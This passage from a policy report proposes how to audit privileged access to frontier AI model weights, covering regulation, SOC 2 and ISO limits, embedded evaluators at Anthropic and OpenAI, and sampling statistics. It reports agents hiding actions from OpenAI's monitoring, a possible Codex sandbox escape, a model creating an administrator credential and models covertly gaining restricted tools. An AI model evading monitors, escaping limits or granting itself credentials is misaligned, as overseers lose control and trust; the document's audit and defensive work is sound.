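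Since the end of 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. A regulator could similarly approve an AI developer's process for granting and removing access to its weights, and the developer could then change its model as often as it liked. But even a well-written process doesn't prevent people from creating accounts outside it, so someone would still have to search the running systems for such accounts.

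The other duties don't depend on approval. A law could require developers to report any unrecorded account that could have copied or changed a frontier model's weights, within ten working days of starting to close it. It could also let a regulator inspect the logs, and neither rule would delay a release.

A developer that searched properly for the first time might find dozens of unrecorded accounts, most of them harmless leftovers, and a small state office could spend months reading the reports. Limiting the reporting duty to accounts that could reach the model weights would reduce the number of reports. Developers might also search less eagerly if they had to report every account they found. The law could reduce this problem by not penalizing a company for accounts it finds and reports itself, while keeping the fines for accounts it conceals.

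## What existing audits and outside evaluators check at AI developers

Large AI developers already pay for some outside security checks, usually SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, mostly because business customers ask for them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Each of these checks could include some review of privileged access, but none was designed to find accounts missing from the records.

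### SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls, judged against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Under the criteria, the company should authorise people before giving them logins, limit each person's access to what the job needs, and remove access when it is no longer needed. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

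The company sets the scope of the audit, because the auditor examines only the system that the company's managers describe. A developer can describe the service that answers customers' requests and leave out the clusters where it trains unreleased models. It can also leave out the controls that its cloud provider operates, if the omission is disclosed in the report.

Within that scope, the auditor tests samples. To check that managers approve administrator rights, she might ask for a list of everyone who received them during the year, pick 25 names and look for an approval for each. She should also check that the list is complete, often by watching someone run the query that produces it. But the query covers only the login system it runs on, so no sample from its results can include an account held elsewhere. The auditor could find all 25 approvals in order and give a clean opinion in good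 faith, even if another system held an unapproved administrator account.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The company chooses the scope of its certification and states which of the standard's 93 listed controls it applies and why it omits the rest. One of these controls requires the company to restrict and manage privileged access rights. A certification body reviews the company's documents, then checks a sample of its practices against them. It returns every year and repeats the full assessment every three years. The certificate shows that the company has a process for managing privileged access, but contains no test results. A Type 2 SOC 2 report is more useful to an outsider with questions about access because it lists each test and any failures, but companies usually share it only under a confidentiality agreement.

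OpenAI and Anthropic both advertise SOC 2 Type 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, and Google Cloud has both for the services through which businesses use Gemini. xAI advertises a SOC 2 report for its business products. OpenAI has described its SOC 2 report as covering its API and the business versions of ChatGPT. These scopes follow what customers buy, which doesn't include training clusters. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that outside assurance at frontier developers extended to controls across the whole organisation.

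### What developers say about access to weights

Developers make more specific claims about weights in their own security documents. In May 2025, when Anthropic tightened security for Claude Opus 4, it said that access to the weights required a second person's approval and that it limited the rate at which data could leave the systems holding them. The rate limit works because weights are large. If they took up one terabyte, an intruder would need a little over two hours to copy them out at one gigabit per second, but more than nine days at ten megabits per second, which would give the company much longer to notice.

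OpenAI published similar claims in 2024. It said that access to storage holding research weights required approval from several people, and that its research environment could send data only to listed internet addresses.

An undocumented administrator account could defeat both kinds of control. The approval rule applies only to people who request access through the approval system, and a storage administrator may not need to. Similarly, a network administrator may be able to raise the limit on outgoing data. An outside check would therefore have to cover the people who can change these controls as well as those who use them.

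Anthropic's 2025 standard also did not cover the insiders whose privileges matter most. Anthropic designed it to stop most attackers, including ordinary insiders, but not "sophisticated insiders", roughly those who already had lasting access to systems that process weights or could request it.

No published outside review seems to have tested two-person approval or the limits on outgoing data at either company. SOC 2 auditors may have tested these controls if they were in scope. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that some of OpenAI's barriers to the internet could fail, but it did not show that the barriers around its model weights would fail.

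A fired OpenAI employee's account, if accurate, suggests that even routine removals of access can be missed. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint reports that OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher, in autumn 2026. Wang said the company told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said that she had asked OpenAI to remove this access nearly a year earlier, that it had not done so, and that she had then opened a sensitive message by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

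### RAND's five security levels

In a 2024 report on securing model weights, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels based on which attackers a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | 10 people, up to $1 million |
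| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, up to $1 billion |

Level 3 is the first to mention insiders explicitly. RAND's recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people who can access them, and running a programme to detect insider threats. For level 5, RAND adds physical limits on the bandwidth leaving those systems and completely isolated networks for work on the weights. Nevo and colleagues expected protection against the most capable states to take years of further investment.

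Undocumented access can give an outsider the same privileges as an insider. A gang that buys the password to a forgotten administrator account, for example, doesn't have to recruit or deceive an employee. A developer could therefore have level 3 defences on every route it knows about and still be breached by a much weaker attacker.

No one who has inspected a frontier developer's systems appears to have publicly rated it against these levels. Google's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a RAND level for some dangerous capabilities, but a recommendation doesn't show what Google has achieved. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, grades developers on safety using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, which can't reveal an account the company doesn't know about. Hacktron's and Cathedral's tests provide more direct evidence about office software and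 code, but RAND's levels concern the weights.

### How an internal audit department could help

Most large listed companies and banks have an internal audit department, which reports to the board and is supposed to see everything it needs. Gomez and colleagues describe four choices a frontier developer would face in setting one up.

| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| What to audit | The models; the systems around them, such as access controls and logs; how the company makes decisions | Findings about models go out of date fastest. Reviews of decision-making are cheap but can miss technical failures. |
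| Who does it | Employees; employees with outside specialists; an outside firm | An outside firm looks more independent but has to receive more secrets. |
| How often | Yearly; twice a year or quarterly; after an unexpected event; continuously | Frequent audits are more current but take up more of the staff's time. |
| What auditors see | Organisation charts and policies; procedures; interviews and incident records; logs, settings and weights | Each step gives better evidence and does more damage if it leaks. |

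Privileged access is part of the systems around the models. Gomez and colleagues think these systems are easier to audit than models, because ordinary IT auditors already have most of the skills. An audit of policies alone would be cheaper still, but it may not show what a company does in practice. They cite Equifax, the credit agency that hackers breached in 2017, which had written incident-handling policies and a risk register but had not patched flaws it knew about.

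They favour a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists. Employees can work with sensitive material without sending it elsewhere, and outsiders make the results more credible. But auditors shouldn't audit a control they recently helped to design, and much of a developer's technical talent may have helped to design the controls being audited. A company can also change the arrangement as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, moved from an outside firm to a mostly in-house team between 2018 and 2024.

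To limit what outsiders see, Gomez and colleagues suggest that outside specialists could rely on answers that the internal auditors have checked. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed a 2025 Anthropic report on sabotage risk mainly through written answers, interviews and a checklist. That can expose weak reasoning, but it would work badly for hidden accounts because people can't answer questions about an account they don't know exists. For these accounts, the auditors need the technical evidence in the table's last row. If the company withholds it, the auditors should say that they can offer only limited assurance.

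A yearly audit would also leave long gaps. Gomez and colleagues put major model releases at about 110 days apart, so roughly three could happen between audits. They consider continuous, automated checks most suitable for the systems around the models. But a program that compares accounts every night must be able to read the settings of every system, so it needs a powerful service account, which must also be audited. The paper is a design study and does not measure how many faults such a department would find at an AI developer.

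### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to bring in such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same.

Six days later, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the work will include testing models and their safeguards and checking whether models behave as intended. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

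CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, under an arrangement announced on 15 October, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing the redacted content.

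The ban on seeing model architecture would hardly affect an audit of accounts, since the auditor needs to know who can copy the weights. The ban on seeing customer data could matter more, because a serving system's logs may record administrators' actions alongside customers' conversations. Anthropic would have to separate the two before METR could read the logs.

Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluator. First-tier evaluators do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions. METR is in the third tier, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said in October that its other partnerships were at an early stage with more limited access. Those partnerships presumably include Accenture's, although Anthropic's September announcement had described embedded evaluators as having access comparable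 to an employee's.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried a smaller version from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and they used OpenAI devices that never left the building.

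The two evaluators found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. They also found a possible way for Codex agents to escape their security restrictions and act with the user's full permissions. An agent limited to editing one folder could then have gained access to everything its user could reach. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

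OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, which the evaluators could not then disclose independently. They said they expected more openness in future.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which reproduces many of the terms, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls well short of what Altman promised.

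| Evaluator | What it will examine | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second study of monitoring is not yet settled |
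| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for misaligned behaviour | Six weeks; it can't publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Suppose an engineer mentioned an old administrator login that still worked. An evaluator with access to the login system could confirm this without OpenAI's help, but one that could only talk to staff might be unable to publish it.

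Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI fired two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, at about the same time as Wang. It said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information, which they deny. Korbak, who has an interest in the dispute, told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. An employee unsure of the rules might well say nothing about a forgotten account.

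### Whether the evaluators are independent enough

On 18 September more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. According to the Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, their minimum conditions are that AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and that no payment depends on what it finds.

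Accenture seems to fail the condition about other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. A critical report could damage a partner whose products Accenture helps to sell. Anthropic is also paying for the evaluation.

METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it has been using its own funds. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR reviewed Claude Opus 5.5 without payment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

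Anthropic replies that the work is too urgent to wait for better funding, and that the money should eventually come from a shared pool or from governments. It also says evaluators don't reduce its own responsibility for safety. Both companies have another reason to want control, since an evaluator who moves to a rival could take trade secrets. OpenAI says its terms balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments.

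The worry about secrets is reasonable and justifies redacting technical details, but not letting the company decide which questions an evaluator may ask. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes this objection to OpenAI's November agreements, which give the company the final say over much of what evaluators investigate and set different terms for each evaluator. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Independent funding wouldn't solve this problem, because METR funds its own work and still got a narrower study than it had proposed.

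Even a fully independent team might be too small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He may be inclined to favour bigger audits because his firm works in security, but experience at OpenAI supports him. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

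### Whether privileged access is anyone's job

None of the published remits includes an audit of privileged access. Accenture's remit covers models and their safeguards, and OpenAI's four agreements cover training, model behaviour and monitoring. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, which covers its earlier work with outsiders, describes tests of what models can do, including hacking and deception. The recent reviews in METR's list of publications, which runs to 5 November, concern automated research, misaligned models and the monitoring of agents.

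METR's position at Anthropic gives it the best chance of doing such an audit. It is allowed to report on the company's practices, and Anthropic says embedded evaluators can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. A promise that two people must approve access to the weights would be a good one to check. But METR would need permission to query the login systems, and probably more people with ordinary IT security experience. Its staff might also prefer to spend their time on questions about models that few others can answer.

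It is less certain that other assessments will cover administrator accounts. OpenAI links its November agreements to the White House accord. Under that accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The term "safety controls" could cover administrator accounts, but the first round of assessments doesn't include them. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could also include them.

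### The evaluator's own account

Bringing in evaluators creates more privileged access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence research institute the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), sets out the risks. It draws on 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and Google supported the project.

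One framework has three levels of access to a model. At the first, the evaluator can only send requests and read the answers. At the second, she can also see some of the model's internal workings or retrain it on her own data. At the third, she has full access, including to the weights. Higher levels allow better tests, but misuse would do more harm.

Hurel and colleagues identify seven kinds of risk. Five concern what could happen to the model or to information about it:

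- theft of the model itself;
- theft of enough know-how to rebuild it;
- changes to the model;
- bypassing its safeguards;
- accidental exposure.

The remaining two, stolen credentials and access that outlasts its purpose, can make any of the others worse, and both are known problems at ordinary companies. In August 2025, for example, attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that many businesses had connected to their Salesforce customer records, and used them to copy large amounts of data. The customers had approved the chatbot's access, so reviewing a list of approved connections would not have revealed the theft.

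The example given for lingering access is less convincing because it involved a wrong setting, not an evaluator's login that should have expired. An Anthropic contractor had left a folder of instructions open to anyone on the internet. The Mythos incident is more relevant because it reportedly involved an evaluation contractor's login. Meta's experience in 2023 shows what can happen at the highest level of access. It gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

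The framework recommends familiar precautions, such as granting the least access that a test needs and setting an end date, and assigns each one to the developer, the evaluator or both. This division matters because Anthropic can close a METR employee's account but may not know that the employee has changed jobs unless METR tells it.

Some of these precautions weaken the evaluation. OpenAI's escorts and its rule that devices stay in the building made theft harder, but employees might say less to an evaluator who has an escort. Giving evaluators' accounts an end date avoids this problem. Apollo's six people are due to work at OpenAI for four months, so their accounts could expire automatically when that period ends, with a named OpenAI employee responsible for any extension.

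The framework covers access to models, their data and the machines they run on. It doesn't list staff email or internal chat, although an evaluator with employee-like access may be able to search both. Passwords often turn up in chat, as GitGuardian found in its customers' systems. An evaluator could therefore have much more access than the company meant to grant.

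## How to audit privileged access at an AI developer

No single standard describes a complete audit of privileged access at an AI developer, but published guidance covers most of the parts. The largest source is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a general catalogue of safeguards for computer systems. An auditor can combine the catalogue's rules on accounts, logs and independent testing with ordinary statistics that estimate how much a search has missed. This combination is a proposal, and no AI developer seems to have published the results of such an audit.

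NIST wrote the catalogue for organisations of every kind, so the auditor has to decide which rules matter most for model weights. NIST's project to adapt the catalogue to AI, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, will cover weights but is unfinished. The catalogue also lets each organisation set some details itself, such as how often it reviews accounts. One company could review them every month and another every three years, and both would be following the rule.

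### Starting from the weights

The auditor begins with a list of assets, because a list of accounts can't include the ones nobody knows about. Model weights come first, since a company can't undo their theft. The list should include finished models, intermediate versions from training, backups, copies on serving and test machines, and any copies that a partner holds. The company's own register may omit some of these, so the auditor can also search the storage systems for very large files and ask what each one is.

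The auditor then works outwards from each copy of the weights, asking which systems can read or change it and who controls those systems. For example, the storage server may take its settings from a cloud console, and an administrator of the company's login system may be able to reset a console user's password. All three systems are in scope, although only the storage server holds weights. The auditor next examines training code, training data, safety filters and system prompts, because someone who edits them can change what a model does. The systems that keep the logs are also in scope.

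An access audit is only part of what a developer needs to stop the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a first version of a standard for level 5 on RAND's scale. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* includes physical and supply-chain security in level 5, along with protection against hackers and insiders.

The auditor should copy all the records at nearly the same time. If she copies the login system's accounts on Monday and the cloud provider's on Wednesday, an account properly created on Tuesday will look hidden.

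### Building the inventory from six sources

A staff list is a poor starting point because it can miss the shared, guest, emergency, developer, temporary and service accounts that NIST gives as examples of account types. The auditor needs several sources because each one has gaps.

| Source | What it contains | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Login system | Staff and contractors, with their groups | Accounts that exist only on one machine |
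| Cloud permissions | Roles, service accounts and storage rights | Logins inside the rented machines; some access tokens |
| Accounts on each machine | Local users and the keys that let them in | Machines missing from the hardware list |
| Code and build servers | Keys and passwords that programs use | Secrets that staff pasted into chat |
| Network connections | Which machines and outside addresses communicate | Access that nobody used during the recording |
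| Contracts and invoices | Suppliers entitled to enter | Informal arrangements; individual employees' names |

Secret scanners can search code and build servers for credentials, and code-analysis tools may find a password hard-coded in a program. Network records can reveal access that doesn't use an account. For example, a program like the one in ZBT's routers would appear as regular connections to an unfamiliar address.

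Comparing the sources is useful only if they are independent. Many companies have a dashboard that copies the login system's accounts every night, and comparing the dashboard with the login system would only show whether the copying worked. The auditor should therefore query the system that grants access, or watch someone else run the query. It also helps if different administrators control the sources, so that no one person can remove an account from all of them.

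### Reconciling the lists

The same engineer may appear as "jsmith" on one system, a staff number on another and a login key on a third. Staff numbers and key fingerprints (short codes that identify a key) are more reliable than names for matching these records, since two people can share a name and one person can have several accounts. For each account, the auditor notes which sources ought to contain it and investigates any that omit it. For instance, a local login on a training machine needn't appear in the cloud provider's records, but it should be in the access inventory.

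The mismatches differ in urgency:

- **A working account has no entry in the inventory.** This is undocumented access. The auditor finds out what it can reach before deciding how serious it is.
- **The inventory has an entry for an account that no longer exists.** Usually somebody forgot to update the record, but an insider may also have deleted the account because an audit was coming.
- **A log contains actions by an identity that appears in no source.** This needs an immediate investigation. Someone may have deleted the account after using it, or the company may have overlooked a whole system.

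### Working out what each identity can reach

To find effective permissions, the auditor can draw a map with a point for every person, group, program, secret, machine and asset. She draws an arrow from A to B if whoever controls A can read or control B. An identity's effective permissions are everything the arrows lead to from its point, directly or through other points. Software can do this for thousands of accounts, but only if the map includes the indirect routes.

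Suppose the weight storage server lists 12 administrators. The map then reveals two more routes:

| Route to the weights | People who have it | People not already counted |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator of the storage server | 12 | 12 |
| Can edit a script that runs under a service account with access to the weights | 30 | 25 |
| Can read that service account's key on a build server | 40 | 20 |
| **Total** | | **57** |

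A reviewer who checked only the storage server would have missed 45 of the 57 people. The developer could close the third route by moving the key to a place that only the script can read. It could also stop anyone from using the second route alone by requiring a colleague to approve every edit to the script. Only the 12 administrators and anyone who can switch off the approval rule could then copy the weights without help.

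NIST calls the approval rule "dual authorization" and suggests rotating approvers to reduce the risk of collusion. It also warns that a program with more privileges than its users can indirectly give them those privileges. The map therefore needs an arrow from each user of an internal AI search tool to everything the tool can read.

### Finding an owner for every identity

Every account needs one named person who can explain its present purpose. A team name isn't enough, because each member may assume that someone else is responsible. If nobody claims a service account, the auditor can look up who created it, which program uses it and when it last logged in.

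Account owners tend to say they still need all their access, so the auditor should compare their answers with the logs. If an account can change the weights but has only read them for the past six months, it probably needs only read permission. Lack of use is weaker evidence that nobody needs the account, since some jobs run once a year and some accounts are kept for use in disasters.

If the search for an owner fails, engineers can disable the account for an hour during the working day and stand ready to restore it. If nothing breaks, they can disable it for longer. If an account can reach the model weights, the company should cut off that access before looking for the owner.

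### Testing the logs, emergency accounts and removals

**Logs.** The auditor performs some harmless actions with a privileged account, such as copying a dummy weight file, creating a user and changing a log setting, then checks whether the logs show who did what. If they record only her login, they have the same weakness as Fujitsu's early Horizon logs. NIST recommends analysing the full text of privileged commands on a separate system that the people who typed them can't access. It also suggests comparing logins with building records. If an engineer's account logged in from an office machine when badge records show she wasn't there, somebody else may have used the account.

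**Emergency accounts.** NIST uses "emergency accounts" for accounts that staff create quickly during a crisis, and says they should expire automatically. It separates these from "accounts of last resort", the standing accounts that a company keeps for network failures, which it exempts from automatic expiry. The auditor has to check both. She can test the standing accounts with a drill in which staff retrieve the password and log in. An alarm should go off, and someone should change the password afterwards. Every real use of these accounts since the last audit should also match a recorded outage.

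**Removals.** The list of people who have left should come from payroll, because the login system may not record every departure. For everyone who has left or moved to another team, the auditor looks for personal accounts, copied keys, service accounts they owned and shared passwords they knew. Disabling a personal account can take effect late. NIST notes that someone removed from a group may keep access until they next try to open the file. To measure this delay, the company can create a fictional employee, log her in to every system, dismiss her, and time how long each session and key keeps working.

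### Including vendors

NIST advises organisations to document every connection to an outside system and who is responsible for its security. It also advises them to identify the other systems each supplier connects to, since a flaw there can spread to the customer. For each supplier, the auditor asks which individuals can log in, then compares their logins with support requests. A login with no matching request needs an explanation. The auditor runs the same checks on outside evaluators who have access to internal systems.

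One of NIST's optional rules bans privileged access by outsiders, but NIST lets an organisation exempt contractors and guest researchers by treating them as equivalent to employees. A company could therefore adopt the rule without removing any contractor's administrator account. The auditor should list contractors and guest researchers separately from employees, whatever their formal status.

The developer usually can't inspect the accounts of its cloud provider's own administrators, but it can encrypt the weights with keys that the provider doesn't hold and ask for the provider's audit reports. If the weights must be unencrypted in the memory of a rented machine, some risk remains, and the developer's audit report should acknowledge it.

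### Software agents as privileged identities

An AI agent with a key to the code repository belongs in the access inventory for the same reason a service account does, but it is harder to describe because nobody can list in advance everything it will try to do. In a draft NIST paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when its actions may be unpredictable. They also ask how to link each action to the person who authorized it, and who should see an answer an agent assembles from several restricted sources.

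These questions don't have standard answers yet. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* summarizes the comments and invites more. Some of the technical parts already exist. Booth and colleagues consider SPIFFE, which gives each running program its own cryptographic identity, and SCIM, which could let a company create and revoke agents' identities across many systems.

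An inventory of the programs that launch agents is more practical than an inventory of the agents themselves. If 1,000 engineers each start 20 agents a day, a list of all 20,000 would be out of date by the evening. For each program, the inventory can record the most power it can give an agent and the person responsible for it. A separate log can record every agent's model, task, keys, expiry time and human sponsor, along with any other agents it started.

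An agent should have only the permissions that its sponsor holds and its task requires. If an engineer can read 3,000 repositories and asks an agent to fix a fault in two of them, the agent should be able to read only those two, but it can read all 3,000 if it uses the engineer's login.

The auditor can test these limits by telling an agent to open a dummy file outside its task, create a new credential and edit its own log. Each attempt should fail and set off an alarm. She then stops the agent and checks that its keys no longer work, including any it passed to other agents. The company should also match every new credential to a person's request. This check might have caught the administrator credential that an OpenAI model created in July 2026.

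*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) recommends adapting programmes against human insiders to cover AI models. The paper addresses the US government, but its reasoning also applies to AI developers. Insiders are dangerous because they have authorized access, and they can cause harm by mistake as easily as through malice. Yet most government insider-risk policies refer to "a person", so a model with the same access may fall outside them. In experiments, models have covertly gained access to restricted tools, though Pistillo and colleagues caution that models won't necessarily do this in ordinary use. An auditor would limit an agent's access to guard against either malice or mistakes, so she doesn't have to settle whether models will behave this way.

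### Why a random sample fails

Auditors often check a random sample of accounts, which works well for common faults. If 20% of a company's accounts have no owner, a sample of 200 will usually give a figure between about 14% and 26%. Random sampling works less well for hidden accounts because they are much rarer.

Suppose a company has 10,000 accounts and five of them are hidden administrator accounts. The chance that a random sample of *n* accounts includes at least one of the five is roughly

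1 − (1 − *n*/10,000)⁵.

For a sample of 200, this is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the auditor would have to check about 45% of all the accounts. Finding all five is harder still:

| Accounts checked | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding all five |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | Almost zero |
| 1,000 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 4,500 | 95% | 2% |
| 9,900 | Almost 100% | 95% |

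A clean sample is weak evidence that a company has no hidden accounts. Even if there were 148, a sample of 200 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

These figures are also too favourable, because hidden accounts may be missing from the list the auditor samples from, and she may not recognise one when she sees it. For the systems around the weights, the auditor should use software to compare every account across all sources, and manually review only the mismatches.

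### Estimating what the search missed

An auditor can use the overlap between two sources to estimate roughly how many accounts are in neither. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking some fish and counting how many in the next catch are marked.

Suppose the login system lists 400 privileged accounts, a search of the machines finds 300, and 240 appear in both. The two sources together contain 400 + 300 − 240 = 460 different accounts. The login system includes 240 of the 300 accounts on the machines, or 80%. If it also includes 80% of all privileged accounts, then its 400 accounts are 80% of the total:

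400 × 300 / 240 = 500.

The estimate is that 40 accounts are missing from both sources. Chance alone could move the estimated total between about 480 and 520.

The calculation assumes that being in one source doesn't make an account more likely to be in the other. This is seldom true. An account that someone requested through the proper process will probably appear in both sources, while one that an engineer created by hand may appear in neither. The following example gives the same totals as before, but 600 accounts really exist:

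| How staff created the account | Real number | In login system | Found on machines | In both | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the proper process | 350 | 350 | 225 | 225 | 0 |
| By hand | 250 | 50 | 75 | 15 | 140 |
| **Total** | **600** | **400** | **300** | **240** | **140** |

The auditor would still calculate a total of 500 and conclude that she had missed 40 accounts, when she had missed 140. If she knows how staff created each account, she can calculate a total for each group separately. Here that would give the correct total of 600 (350 + 250).

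Deliberately hidden accounts cause a worse error. If an intruder keeps ten accounts out of both sources, the counts of 400, 300 and 240 don't change, so the estimate stays at 500. It is best to treat that figure as a minimum.

The estimate can also be too high. If one source covers mostly cloud accounts and the other mostly local ones, the overlap will be small even if each is complete for the systems it covers. Failing to match two records of the same account also shrinks the overlap. The auditor should compare only sources that ought to cover the same systems, and check the matching by hand before using the result.

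### Measuring the audit with planted accounts

A more direct way to measure the audit is to plant test accounts and count how many the auditors find. If someone outside the audit team plants 20 accounts and the auditors find 17, the measured detection rate is 85%, but with so few accounts the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 62% to 97%. An audit with a true detection rate of 62% would find 17 or more only about one time in 40, and one with a true rate of 97% would find 17 or fewer about as rarely. Finding 85 out of 100 would narrow the interval to about 76% to 91%, but planting 100 accounts takes more work and creates more risk.

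The rate also helps estimate how many real accounts remain. If the auditors found 34 real undocumented accounts, the total is about 34 / 0.85 = 40, so about six remain. The ends of the interval give a range of one to 21. These estimates assume that real hidden accounts are as easy to find as planted ones, but an intruder has probably taken more trouble to hide them, so the number remaining may be higher.

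The accounts that the auditors miss can be more informative than the overall rate:

| Where the test accounts were | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Login system | 5 | 5 |
| Cloud permissions | 5 | 5 |
| Build servers | 5 | 5 |
| Training machines | 5 | 2 |

Five accounts are too few to give a reliable rate for the training machines, but missing three of them is a good reason to search those machines again.

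A planted administrator account could become a real way in, so the company needs some precautions:

- Each account can open only a dummy folder of random data. The asset list labels the folder as weights, so the auditors treat access to it as serious.
- The person who plants the accounts destroys their passwords, so nobody can log in.
- Any attempt to log in sets off an alarm.
- Every account expires on a fixed date, and someone checks afterwards that all 20 are gone.
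- Two people outside the audit team keep the list, and the company's security staff can reach them at any hour.

The planted accounts should have varied creation dates, ideally spread over several months. Otherwise the auditors could find them all by looking for recent additions, a method that would miss an old backdoor. Before the audit starts, the planter should give the board a hash of the list of these accounts. The hash would expose any later change to the list, such as removing accounts the auditors missed. It would also stop an insider from passing off a real hidden account as a test.

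### Grades and repair deadlines

NIST requires a written plan for fixing the weaknesses an assessment finds, but each organisation sets its own timetable. The deadlines below are proposals, based on what each account can reach and how hard its misuse would be to reverse.

| Grade | Example | Block the dangerous access | Finish the repair | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | An undocumented account can copy or change weights, or erase the logs | 24 hours | 7 days | Within 7 days of the repair |
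| High | A listed account can reach the weights for no current purpose | 3 days | 30 days | Within 14 days of the repair |
| Medium | An undocumented administrator account has no known route to the weights | 14 days | 60 days | Within 30 days of the repair |
| Low | A justified account has no owner in the records | Not needed | 90 days | At the next audit |

The auditor should set the grade, because a system's manager has a reason to prefer a lower one. If a repair will be late, a senior executive should approve the delay in writing and give a reason.

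Closing a suspicious account may warn whoever uses it, so investigators might prefer to watch it for a while. If the account can copy model weights, waiting is too dangerous. The company can instead copy the logs, block the account's access to the weights and leave the login working. An intruder may notice the block but won't be able to use the account to copy the weights.

A retester should try the old route again, then look for others like it by searching the whole company for the same password or faulty setting. Contec's failed patch and Replicate's copied token are reasons to do both. If the auditors helped design the repair, somebody else should retest it.

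New accounts will appear after the audit ends. A program can compare the sources every night and report differences. People can repeat the full audit once a year and after any large change to the training or serving systems. NIST accepts that different controls need checking at different intervals.

### A public summary and a confidential annex

The public needs enough information to judge the audit, but not enough to help a thief. The company could publish a summary along these lines, using the figures from the examples above:

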